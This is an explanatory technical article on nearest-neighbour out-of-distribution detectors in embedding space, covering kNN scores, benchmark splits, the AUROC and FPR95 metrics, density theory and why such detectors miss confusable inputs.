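# Why nearest-neighbour detectors in embedding space catch far outliers and miss confusable inputs

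## What is a nearest-neighbour detector for, and what makes an input far or confusable?

A nearest-neighbour detector is meant to detect inputs that a machine-learning system should not answer, a task called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It compares each new input with a store of known ones and flags the input if even the closest of them are far away. An in-distribution (ID) input is of the kind that developers built or trained the system to handle. An OOD input, which the detector should flag, comes from a different source or class.

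A detector is needed because a classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, which usually has no entry for "none of these". An input that fits none of the classes is still assigned to one, often with very high confidence, as Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) point out in *In or Out?*. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give the example of a model that recognises certain types of skin lesion. In a clinic, it may receive pictures of other skin conditions or of skin with no lesion, and it will still return a lesion type.

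The same problem occurs in chatbots. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) describe a personal finance assistant that mistakes an unsupported request for a supported one and gives an unrelated reply. They regard such requests as inevitable because few users know exactly what a system can do. They consider missing an unsupported request worse than flagging a supported one, because a needless flag makes the user rephrase the question, while a miss produces a completely wrong response. In other settings, a flag may call in a human, put a machine into a safe state or withhold the prediction.

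A method that needs only examples of what is known is appealing because nobody can model all possible unknowns or collect training examples of them all. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, stress that a detector in service receives OOD data from sources it was not fitted on.

Whether an input is OOD depends on its label. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines OOD formally using pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y its label. A distribution is OOD relative to the ID distribution if, for every share δ below 1, some region of pairs holds more than δ of the OOD probability and a vanishingly small amount of the ID probability. A picture of a car is OOD for a collection of labelled animals, because the pair "car picture, car" has no probability in the ID distribution. A blurry picture of a dog is still ID. But a detector receives only x, and two photographs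 that look nearly alike can have different labels that make one ID and the other OOD.

### Embeddings and the reference bank

A nearest-neighbour detector measures distance in a space that a neural network has learned, because comparing raw inputs works poorly. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that two pictures can differ little pixel by pixel and yet lie far apart in such a space. The network that maps inputs into this space is the encoder, and the vector it produces for an input is the input's embedding, or features. In an image classifier, the embedding usually comes from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used a network that turns a picture of 32 by 32 pixels into 512 numbers,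 which can be treated as coordinates to measure how far apart two pictures are.

The reference bank is the stored set of embeddings of known ID inputs, normally the training set. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, the bank holds 50,000 vectors, which the encoder computes only once. The encoder then embeds each new input, and the detector finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the bank, called the kNN score. Sun and colleagues set the threshold without using any OOD examples, choosing a value that lets a high share of ID inputs, typically 95%, pass.

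A bank takes up memory, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues warn that it may expose training examples to privacy attacks because it consists of their representations. Someone who has a model but neither its training data nor a ready-made bank cannot use the method. More importantly, the method assumes that OOD inputs lie relatively far from ID ones in embedding space, which is a safe assumption for some inputs.

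### Far outliers and confusable inputs

Suppose a classifier for ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, receives a close-up of woven cloth that fills the frame, and no ImageNet class covers what the picture shows. The picture has no animal, vehicle or utensil, and no foreground or background. It is a far outlier, which is an OOD input that differs from ID inputs both in meaning and in general appearance or topic.

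A northern elephant seal is a confusable input for the same classifier because it looks like an ID input but belongs to none of the ID classes. ImageNet-1K has a class for sea lions but none for elephant seals. Bitterwolf and colleagues count elephant seals as OOD because they differ biologically from sea lions, for example in having no external ears. Nearly everything else in the photograph, including the wet hide, the flippers and the beach, could appear in a photograph of a sea lion.

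In text, too, a request to a bank's chatbot for a lentil soup recipe is a far outlier, while a request for a banking service that the chatbot does not offer is a confusable input. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, built tests of confusable inputs. From 15 banking intents (things a user wants done), they withheld five that resembled some of the other ten. For example, the system learned to handle questions about the balance of a bill, while questions about when a bill is due became OOD. Both sets of questions contain "bill", "pay", "need", "know" and "due". The researchers needed a new test because the usual unsupported requests were too far from banking. Of 100 they examined from Larson and colleagues' collection, only four had anything to do with banking and none concerned credit cards.

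Whether an input is far or confusable depends on the classifier's classes. The elephant seal is confusable here because the classes include sea lions but not elephant seals. For a classifier of road signs, it would be a far outlier.

### How the benchmarks draw the line

Researchers usually call far inputs far-OOD and confusable ones near-OOD. Most image work takes these groups from OpenOOD, a shared collection of datasets and code. Version 1.5 assigns each dataset as a whole to one group. Lee and Kang still relied on OpenOOD's grouping in October 2026.

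| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Basis of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Image content |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Measured difficulty |

For CIFAR-10, the split between near and far datasets follows what the pictures show. The near datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, show specific objects, as CIFAR-10 does, though theirs include things like bottles and apples. CIFAR-100 also comes from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10, so the two differ little in style. The far datasets show handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365). The curators removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the ID classes.

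This approach was hard to apply to ImageNet-1K because its 1,000 classes are so varied that almost any image is close to one of them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead grouped datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, and put the harder ones in the near group. In the near group, SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K, chosen by their distance from the known classes in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and its makers checked every image to make sure it contained no ImageNet-1K object. In the far group, the iNaturalist set consists of plant images, and OpenImage-O consists of varied photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD.

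If difficulty defines the near group, detectors in general must do worse on it, so a gap on ImageNet-1K is partly a result of how the groups were sorted. The CIFAR-10 split avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that resemblance makes detection harder, even though its images are tiny and it has few classes.

The boundary between near and far has also changed over time. The first version of *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reserved "near" for datasets that differ from the ID data only in meaning, and "far" for those that also differ visibly in style. Its far group for ImageNet-1K contained Textures and two sets of digits, but not iNaturalist or OpenImage-O. A year later both of those were classed as far-OOD. The boundary is therefore a convention, since the images themselves had not changed.

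Part of the difficulty is that "near" and "far" can describe either an input's meaning or its style. A pencil sketch of an elephant seal is near in meaning but far in style, while an ordinary photograph of a wildflower is far in meaning from most ImageNet classes but looks like a typical ImageNet picture. Style can also vary among in-distribution inputs. OpenOOD v1.5 has an additional test with drawings, corrupted copies and new photographs of known classes, all of which a good detector should accept. A detector that responds mostly to style would catch the textures but also wrongly flag the drawings.

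Some images in OOD datasets are wrongly labelled as OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several popular datasets. Excluding unclear images, they found objects from ImageNet-1K classes in 41.6% of SSB-hard and 25.6% of Textures, against 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. An image labelled "striped", for example, may well show a zebra, which is an ImageNet-1K class. A detector that accepts this image is right, but the benchmark records a miss. Some of the apparent failures on SSB-hard are therefore correct decisions, and NINCO is the more trustworthy of the two near-OOD datasets.

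The opposite error, an OOD image labelled as ID, is a useful source of confusable inputs. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, looked for such images among 2,597 pictures in ImageNet's validation set that a recent relabelling had assigned to no ImageNet class. They confirmed 655 as OOD, including a picture of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". These are especially clear examples of confusable inputs, since they went through the same collection process as the ID images and human checkers had accepted them as ID. Another 962 pictures did show an ImageNet class. The annotators could not settle on a label for the remaining 980, even with reverse image search and an AI model's description. For some photographs, people cannot tell from the picture whether it is ID.

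### AUROC and FPR95

Most papers report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution (ID) input. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

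Ten invented inputs show how AUROC and FPR95 are calculated. Five are ID photographs, with kNN scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9; the last is a known animal in an odd pose. The other five are OOD. Three are animals of unlisted species, at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and two are textures, at 1.0 and 1.1. AUROC is the share of the 25 possible pairs of one OOD and one ID input in which the OOD input scores higher. Each texture scores higher than all five ID photographs, which gives 10 such pairs, and each unlisted animal scores higher than four of them, which gives 12. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold lets through at least 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID photographs, all five must pass, so the threshold is 0.9. The three unlisted animals pass as well, so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%.

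Taken separately, the textures have an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0%, while the unlisted animals have an AUROC of 12/15, or 0.80, and an FPR95 of 100%. Pooling groups can hide a complete failure on one of them, and a detector can have a tolerable AUROC on a group yet catch none of it in use.

FPR95 can mislead because some researchers reverse the roles of ID and OOD inputs. They set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. In the example, the threshold would have to drop to just below 0.6 to catch all five OOD inputs, and one of the five ID photographs would be wrongly flagged. The same scores would then give an "FPR95" of 20% instead of 60%, while AUROC would stay at 0.88.

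Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in use, along with papers in which the convention is not stated. Sun and colleagues count accepted OOD inputs, as does the first version of OpenOOD, which treats ID inputs as the positive class. Version 1.5 makes OOD inputs the positive class, and under that definition its FPR95 counts flagged ID inputs. Even a stated convention may be ambiguous. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, defines OOD inputs as positive but sets the threshold at 95% of ID data. FPR95 figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Counting accepted OOD inputs is closer to real use because the threshold depends only on ID data. The reversed version needs a new threshold for every OOD dataset, and people running a detector don't know in advance which OOD inputs will arrive.

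Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured the kNN score's AUROC on ImageNet-1K, using the common image network ResNet-50 as the encoder. It was 0.90 on the far group and 0.71 on the near group.

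## How is the score computed, and which choices matter?

The calculation behind both figures is short. Sun and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

1. Run every training image through the encoder and keep the vector from the penultimate layer.
2. Divide each vector by its own length. All of them now have length one and differ only in direction. Together they form the reference bank.
3. Embed a new input and scale its vector in the same way.
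4. Measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the new vector to every vector in the bank, sort the distances from smallest to largest, and take the k-th, where k is a number chosen in advance. This is the kNN score.
5. Flag the input if its score exceeds the threshold, which typically lets 95% of ID inputs pass.

If developers set the threshold with inputs from the bank, they have to exclude each input's own vector from its neighbours, because that vector is at distance zero. No step uses class labels or the classifier's answer.

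### An example on a circle

Two-dimensional vectors of length one lie on a circle, so each can be described by its angle. Suppose k is 2 and the bank holds three vectors of one class, at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and three of another, at 90, 100 and 110 degrees. The straight-line distance between two points separated by an angle a is 2 sin(a/2).

The bank vector at 10 degrees has a neighbour 10 degrees away on each side, so its score is 2 sin 5°, or 0.17. The one at 0 degrees has its second-nearest neighbour 20 degrees away, so its score is 2 sin 10°, or 0.35. The other four bank vectors each have one of these two scores, so 0.35 is the highest and can serve as the threshold.

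| New input | Angle to its second-nearest bank vector | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200° | 100° | 1.53 | Flag |
| 55° | 35° | 0.60 | Flag |
| 12° | 8° | 0.14 | Accept |

The input at 200 degrees is a far outlier, and its score is more than four times the threshold. The input at 55 degrees lies in the gap between the classes and points in the same direction as the bank's average, so a detector that measured only the angle to that average would rate it as perfectly typical. The kNN score catches it because no bank vector is close to it.

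Suppose the input at 12 degrees belongs to a class that is missing from the bank, like the elephant seal among the sea lions. Its score is lower than that of any vector in the bank, so a threshold strict enough to flag it would also flag all six known vectors. This happens even though all five steps were carried out correctly. The encoder placed the input among the known ones, and no later calculation on distances to the bank can be used to detect that it doesn't belong there.

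### What the distance estimates

A large kNN distance indicates that ID vectors are sparse around the input. Let f(x) be their density at the point x, meaning the share of them per unit of volume. A small ball of radius r around x has some volume V(r), so about n f(x) V(r) of the n bank vectors should fall inside it. The kNN score is the radius r at which the ball holds k of them. Setting n f(x) V(r) equal to k and solving for the density gives

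f(x) ≈ k / (n V(r)).

In d dimensions, V(r) is a constant times rᵈ. Since k, n and the constant are the same for every input, a larger distance always means a lower estimated density, so a threshold on distance is equivalent to a threshold on estimated density. The formula requires no assumption about the shape of the data. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to each class separately to find inputs that a network is likely to misclassify. *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) uses k − 1 in place of k, which makes the estimate approximately right on average but leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

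Scaled vectors of m numbers lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions, so Sun and colleagues raise the distance to the power m − 1 in their density estimate. For their 512-number embeddings the power is 511, and a 1% increase in distance lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 160. The estimate can rank inputs, but its values are of little use as probabilities.

On the circle, the ball becomes an arc. Around 12 degrees, the arc has to extend 8 degrees each way to hold two bank vectors, so the density is 2/(6 × 16), or 0.021 per degree. Around 200 degrees, it has to extend 100 degrees each way, and the density is 0.0017 per degree. The second figure is probably too high, because the nearest bank vector is 90 degrees away and the arc reaches two only by extending into a known class. Zhao and Lai describe the same weakness in general, noting that the estimate is an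 average over the ball, which is large where data are sparse. The error is harmless to a detector as long as the estimate stays below the density at the threshold, here 0.0083.

The choice of k involves a trade-off. For smooth densities on a bounded region, Zhao and Lai prove that the total error is at most a constant times (k/n)^(1/d) + 1/√k. Using more neighbours reduces the second term, which reflects chance, but widens the ball and so increases the first. In 511 dimensions, the first term barely changes with k, from 0.98 for one neighbour out of 50,000 to 0.99 for 50. The bound is therefore almost uninformative unless the embeddings occupy far fewer than 511 dimensions. This is plausible for a trained classifier, but the bound does not establish it. The same gap weakens the optimality proof by Sun and colleagues, which relies on the same estimate.

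### Scaling the vectors to length one

Sun and colleagues tested the main choices on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50 trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. They averaged FPR95 over four collections of plants, scenes and textures. These images are far outliers, so the settings that scored best may not be the best for confusable inputs.

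Scaling mattered most, improving FPR95 by 61 points to 38.5%. This implies that the detector accepted about 99.5% of OOD inputs without scaling, whereas random guessing would accept 95%. It did worse than guessing at this threshold because many ID inputs lay farther from their neighbours than OOD inputs did.

Sun and colleagues' explanation is that ID inputs had longer embeddings, and distances between long vectors can be large even when the angle is small. In an invented example, an ID input's embedding and its nearest bank vector both have length 10 and are 40 degrees apart, so the distance between them is 6.8. An OOD input's embedding has length 2, and its nearest bank vector has length 5 and lies at a right angle to it. That distance is 5.4, so the OOD input looks more familiar than the ID one. After scaling all the vectors to length 1, the distances are 0.68 for the ID input and 1.41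 for the OOD input, so the ID input is correctly ranked as more familiar.

ID embeddings are not always longer, though. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that OOD embeddings were longer in some widely used pretrained networks. They also found that length varied strongly between and within classes. Part of this variation has little to do with whether an input is known. A plain black image, for instance, often activates a network only weakly and so gets a short embedding. The 61-point gain was measured on one network, and other encoders may gain much less. Scaling also discards length when it would have helped separate ID from OOD inputs.

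Some implementations use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, instead of Euclidean distance. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank neighbours identically. *OODD* (2025) therefore treats them as equivalent for the decision and uses the cosine because it takes less computation.

### How many neighbours, and how large a bank

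With k = 1, a single stray vector in the bank can make the detector miss outliers near it. If a mislabelled training picture had put a bank vector at 200 degrees on the circle, a new input there would score 0. With k = 2, it would still score 1.41, far above the threshold of 0.35.

Too large a k causes a different error. Each class on the circle has three bank vectors, so with k = 4 the fourth neighbour of an ordinary input at 10 degrees comes from the other class, and the input scores 1.29. The input in the gap at 55 degrees scores only 0.77, so it looks more normal than the ordinary input.

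Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000. The best was 1,000 with the full ImageNet bank and 10 with a random 1% of it. This agrees with the density formula, in which k and n appear only as the ratio k/n. If the bank shrinks a hundredfold, dividing k by 100 keeps the ball about the same size. With the smaller bank, FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, and AUROC stayed at 0.91.

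No single value of k suits every dataset. The same researchers used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which is 1% of a class, and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, which is 40% of a class because each class has only 500 training images. In ImageNet, 1,000 neighbours are roughly a whole class. *MahaVar* (2026) uses k = 3 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1 for CIFAR-100, with a reduced bank. When classes differ in size, a fixed k covers a larger share of the smaller ones. Li and colleagues avoid this by searching each class separately, with k proportional to its size.

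Another option is to average the distances to all k neighbours instead of taking only the k-th. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019) gives one formula for both, which raises each of the k distances to a power q, averages the results, and takes the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the plain average, and as q grows it approaches the largest distance, which is the k-th. Sun and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well when each used its best k. They kept the k-th distance because it leads directly to the density estimate.

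Researchers now use the name "kNN" for either version. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) takes the average, and so does *Catalyst* (2026), whose three-step definition also leaves out length scaling. Given how much scaling mattered on ImageNet, two papers that report a "kNN" result may have tested quite different detectors.

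The choice of encoder affected the results more than the size of the bank or the choice between k-th and average distance. FPR95 was 38.5% with a contrastively trained ResNet-50 and 54.7% with one trained as an ordinary classifier. Contrastive training adds an output layer of 128 numbers, but measuring distances there gave worse results on all four test collections than using the 2,048 numbers of the penultimate layer. Sun and colleagues suggest that the smaller layer preserves less information. Capping unusually high activations, which are more common for OOD inputs, reduced FPR95 from 38.5% to 26.5%.

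### Other ways to measure isolation

A kernel density estimate also measures how crowded the area around a point is, but it fixes the width of the neighbourhood and lets the number of neighbours vary. The simplest form counts the bank vectors within a set distance, and smoother forms give nearer vectors more weight. On the circle, a window of 15 degrees each way contains three bank vectors around 12 degrees and none around 55 or 200 degrees. The last two points therefore get the same count, although their kNN scores differ clearly, at 0.60 and 1.53. A window wide enough to reach bank vectors from both points would blur detail where vectors are dense. For smooth densities that fade out gradually, such as the Gaussian, Zhao and Lai prove that a kNN estimate with a cap on the distance converges faster in total error than a kernel estimate.

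The local outlier factor (LOF) addresses a weakness of the kNN score, which is that one threshold must serve both tight and loose classes. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the problem with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight one. The stray point is closer to the tight cluster than the loose points are to one another, so a distance threshold that flags it also flags points in the loose cluster.

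LOF compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. For each of the point's k nearest neighbours, it takes the distance from the point to that neighbour or the distance from that neighbour to its own k-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. Taking the larger distance smooths out chance differences. The point's local density is the inverse of the average of these distances, and LOF is the neighbours' average local density divided by the point's. It is close to 1 for a point deep inside a cluster, whether tight or loose, and higher for a point that is more isolated than its neighbours.

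The difference shows on the circle if the first class moves closer together, to 0, 1 and 2 degrees, and the second stays where it was. The loose class keeps the kNN threshold at 0.35, so an input at 8 degrees passes easily with a score of 0.12. Its LOF, calculated from the angles with k = 2, is 3.8, while the six bank vectors have LOFs between 0.9 and 1.3. LOF would therefore catch this input, which resembles a confusable input just outside a compact class.

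On real embeddings, LOF did worse. Sun and colleagues gave several older outlier detectors the same CIFAR-10 embeddings, from a network with contrastive training, and averaged the results over five OOD collections of house numbers, textures and scenes:

| Method | How it detects an outlier | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN score | Large distance to the k-th neighbour | 11.1% | 0.98 |
| Local outlier factor | Lower density than its neighbours | 40.1% | 0.93 |
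| Principal components | Large values in directions where ID data vary little | 37.3% | 0.83 |
| One-class SVM | Position outside a boundary fitted around ID data | 52.3% | 0.65 |
| Isolation forest | Few random cuts needed to separate it from the rest | 65.5% | 0.77 |

The comparison somewhat favours the kNN score. Sun and colleagues chose its k by validation but list one fixed setting for each of the other methods, and their one-class SVM setting allowed up to half of the training vectors to fall outside the boundary. The OOD collections also consist largely of far outliers, so they do not test LOF's advantage near compact classes.

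Results on other kinds of data are more mixed. Gu and colleagues compared such methods on raw measurements, with the anomalies mixed into the reference data. LOF's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.13 higher than that of the k-th distance on three datasets with 617 to 4,970 measurements per item, but 0.04 to 0.17 lower on two with about 30. Isolation forest had the lowest failure rate on a large corpus of synthetic benchmarks but did poorly on the three high-dimensional datasets, where its random cuts probably miss many of the measurements. The kNN score's clear lead on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects the embeddings as well as the method. Contrastive training had already gathered each class into a compact group, which suits a plain distance.

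### Memory and time

The full ImageNet bank holds about 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers each. At four bytes per number, it takes up 10.5 gigabytes, compared with about 0.1 gigabytes for the 50,000 shorter vectors of CIFAR-10. An exact search compares each new input with every vector in the bank, which requires about 2.6 billion subtractions per input for ImageNet.

Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a software library for fast neighbour search, and measured a total time of 10.5 milliseconds per image. Scoring images directly from the classifier's output took 7.0 milliseconds, so the search added about 50%. Approximate search can handle much larger banks because it doesn't compare every pair, but it may miss some true neighbours. Sampling the bank is simpler. Keeping 1% of the vectors reduces memory to about 0.1 gigabytes and total time to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as without a search.

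## Why does distance catch far outliers?

If an embedding is far from the bank, ID inputs are rare around it. This is a reason to flag the input only if OOD inputs are comparatively common there. The best possible detector would therefore compare the density of ID embeddings at a point z, f_in(z), with the density of OOD embeddings at that point, f_out(z).

Suppose the detector may wrongly flag 5% of ID inputs. Flagging a small region around z adds false alarms in proportion to f_in(z) and catches OOD inputs in proportion to f_out(z). The detector should therefore flag regions in descending order of the ratio f_out(z)/f_in(z) until it reaches the 5% limit. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the ratio therefore also achieves the best possible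 AUROC and FPR95, since both depend only on how many OOD inputs a score catches at each false-alarm rate.

The kNN score estimates only the ID density f_in, because nobody knows the OOD density f_out in advance. This is enough if OOD inputs spread evenly over the regions where ID inputs are rare. In those regions f_out(z) equals a constant c, so the ratio f_out(z)/f_in(z) is c/f_in(z), which rises as the ID density falls. Ranking inputs by this ratio, by low ID density or by kNN distance then gives the same order.

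### The theorem and its assumption

Sun and colleagues state this argument as a theorem, their Theorem 6.1. They suppose that a share ε of incoming inputs is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with embedding z is ID is

P(ID | z) = (1 − ε) f_in(z) / [(1 − ε) f_in(z) + ε f_out(z)].

An ideal detector accepts the input if this probability is at least some chosen level β. The theorem replaces both densities with estimates. For f_in it uses the kNN estimate k/(b n rᵐ⁻¹), where r is the kNN distance, m is the number of values in an embedding and b is a constant. For f_out it uses c wherever the estimated ID density is below a cutoff t, and zero everywhere else, with

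t = βεc / [(1 − β)(1 − ε)].

The theorem then states that

r ≤ [k / (b n t)]^(1/(m−1)) exactly when the estimated P(ID | z) ≥ β.

Accepting every input within a certain kNN distance is the same as accepting every input whose estimated probability of being ID is high enough. If one input in ten is OOD and β is 0.5, then t is c/9. The detector then accepts an input even where the ID density is only a ninth of the OOD density, because ID inputs are nine times as common overall. In practice nobody knows ε or c, but they affect only the threshold, not the ranking of inputs.

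The theorem concerns an estimated probability, which is only as reliable as the density estimate. It rules out confusable inputs by assumption. The cutoff t is also the density at which the detector starts to flag inputs, so the assumption puts no OOD inputs in the region that the detector accepts, and the estimated probability of being ID there is exactly 1.

### When OOD inputs gather among known ones

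On the circle from the earlier example, the detector accepts two arcs of 40 degrees, one around each class, and flags the other 280 degrees. If OOD inputs spread evenly over those 280 degrees, their density is 0.0036 per degree. Now suppose half of them belong to a missing class whose embeddings fall between 5 and 15 degrees, while the other half stay spread over the 280 degrees. The missing class has a density of 0.05 per degree on its arc.

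| Input | kNN score | ID density per degree | Ratio, even spread | Ratio, half gathered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200° | 1.53 | 0.0017 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 55° | 0.60 | 0.0048 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 12° | 0.14 | 0.021 | 0 | 2.4 |

If the OOD inputs are spread evenly, the ratio and the kNN score rank the three inputs identically. If half of the OOD inputs gather in the first class instead, the best test would flag the input at 12 degrees first, but the kNN score still ranks it as the least suspicious. The theorem does not cover this case. Even the best test would flag some known inputs here, because they share the arc from 5 to 15 degrees with the OOD inputs. If ID and OOD embeddings had exactly the same distribution, the ratio would be 1 everywhere and no score computed from the embedding could exceed an AUROC of 0.5.

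The detector catches every far outlier that falls where the ID density is below the threshold, even if the outliers form a tight cluster. They need to be spread evenly only for the claim that no other score could do better.

Whether OOD inputs spread evenly also depends on the encoder. Suppose a second encoder carries the same information but stretches one region to twice its volume. The ID and OOD densities both halve there, so their ratio stays the same, but the kNN score rises because the ID vectors are farther apart. The best test would give the same results with either encoder, while the kNN score may rank the same inputs differently.

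### Distance and confidence far from the data

A classifier's own confidence is a simpler score because it needs no bank, but it can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is a function with finitely many linear pieces. Multiplying an input by a growing factor a eventually moves it into one piece, where it stays. Within that piece, each class score is a straight-line function of a, so the lead of the class with the largest slope grows without limit.

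When the scores of two classes differ by a, confidence is 73% at a = 1, 99.3% at a = 5 and 99.995% at a = 10. Hein and colleagues show that confidence approaches 100% as an input moves farther out in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in the final piece. Dividing all class scores by a constant, a common way to reduce confidence, delays this rise but doesn't prevent it.

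They also prove the opposite for a classifier based on distance. In a radial basis function network, each training point contributes to the class scores, and its contribution shrinks as the input moves away from it. Far from all training points, every contribution approaches zero, and each of K classes receives a probability close to 1/K. The kNN score also depends on distance, measured in embedding space. If the nearest bank vector is a distance D away, the score is at least D. For this reason, Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine a classifier's confidence score with a nearest-neighbour score.

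But this guarantee applies to embeddings, and a picture far from all training pictures may still have an embedding close to the bank. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) applies the straight-line argument to the embedding, which also becomes a straight-line function of a. As a grows, the embedding gets longer but its direction settles. After scaling to length one, it therefore approaches a fixed point, and the kNN score stops rising. If that point lies near a known class, the detector accepts the input however large a becomes.

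Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about confidence does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and a picture cannot be multiplied by an ever larger factor. On real data, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that confidence often falls as inputs become less like the training data. Across eight datasets of images and text, predictions moved towards the best constant guess, meaning the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that guess is the share of each class in the training data.

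Kang and colleagues found that, in the later layers, unfamiliar inputs produce activations that fit poorly with the directions the weights respond to, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the network's built-in constants dominate the output. They also found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network. Their tests mostly used rotated, noisy or redrawn versions of things the network had learned to label, so they are weaker evidence about new classes. Confidence can grow far from the training data but doesn't always, so which score detects far outliers better has to be measured.

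### Results on far datasets

Sun and colleagues compared the kNN score with several logit-based scores, which use the classifier's outputs. One of the strongest was energy, which combines all the class scores into a single number before the classifier turns them into probabilities. For CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-18 and five OOD datasets, with these FPR95 results:

| OOD dataset | kNN, ordinary training | kNN, contrastive training | Energy, ordinary training |
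|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.0% | 2.4% | 54.4% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 18.5% | 1.8% | 10.2% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 24.7% | 20.1% | 27.5% |
| Textures | 26.7% | 8.1% | 55.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 47.8% | 23.0% | 42.8% |
| Average | 29.2% | 11.1% | 38.0% |

With ordinary training, the distance score worked much better than the energy score on house numbers and textures, but worse on two of the three scene collections. Contrastive training improved the kNN score on all five datasets, probably because it makes classes more compact, which leaves more empty space where outliers can fall.

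The number of classes also matters. For another network, DenseNet-101 with contrastive training, average FPR95 over the same five datasets was 12.2% with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and 37.3% with CIFAR-100.

For ImageNet-1K, Sun and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches:

| OOD dataset | kNN, ResNet-50, ordinary | kNN, ResNet-50, contrastive | kNN, vision transformer | Energy, ResNet-50, ordinary |
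|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 59.8% | 30.2% | 7.3% | 55.7% |
| SUN (scenes) | 68.9% | 49.0% | 48.4% | 59.3% |
| Places (scenes) | 78.2% | 59.2% | 56.5% | 64.9% |
| Textures | 10.9% | 15.6% | 39.9% | 53.7% |
| Average | 54.7% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 58.4% |

The result depends on the encoder more than the averages show. The contrastive ResNet-50 and the vision transformer have almost the same average, but the transformer accepted far fewer plants and far more textures. With the ordinary ResNet-50, the kNN score's lead over energy comes entirely from Textures. On the other three datasets, the kNN score accepted an average of 69% of the images, and energy accepted 60%. Energy also had a higher average AUROC over all four datasets, 0.86 against 0.84.

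Places was hard for all three encoders, but part of the apparent failure comes from the dataset. Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from ImageNet-1K classes in 59.5% of the Places images they inspected, again leaving out unclear ones. Some Places categories overlap with known classes, such as "hayfield" with "hay" and "lagoon" with "seashore". A perfect detector that accepted 95% of ID images would therefore accept about 57% of Places. The contrastive network's 59.2% is close to that figure, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the accepted images were the ones containing ImageNet-1K objects.

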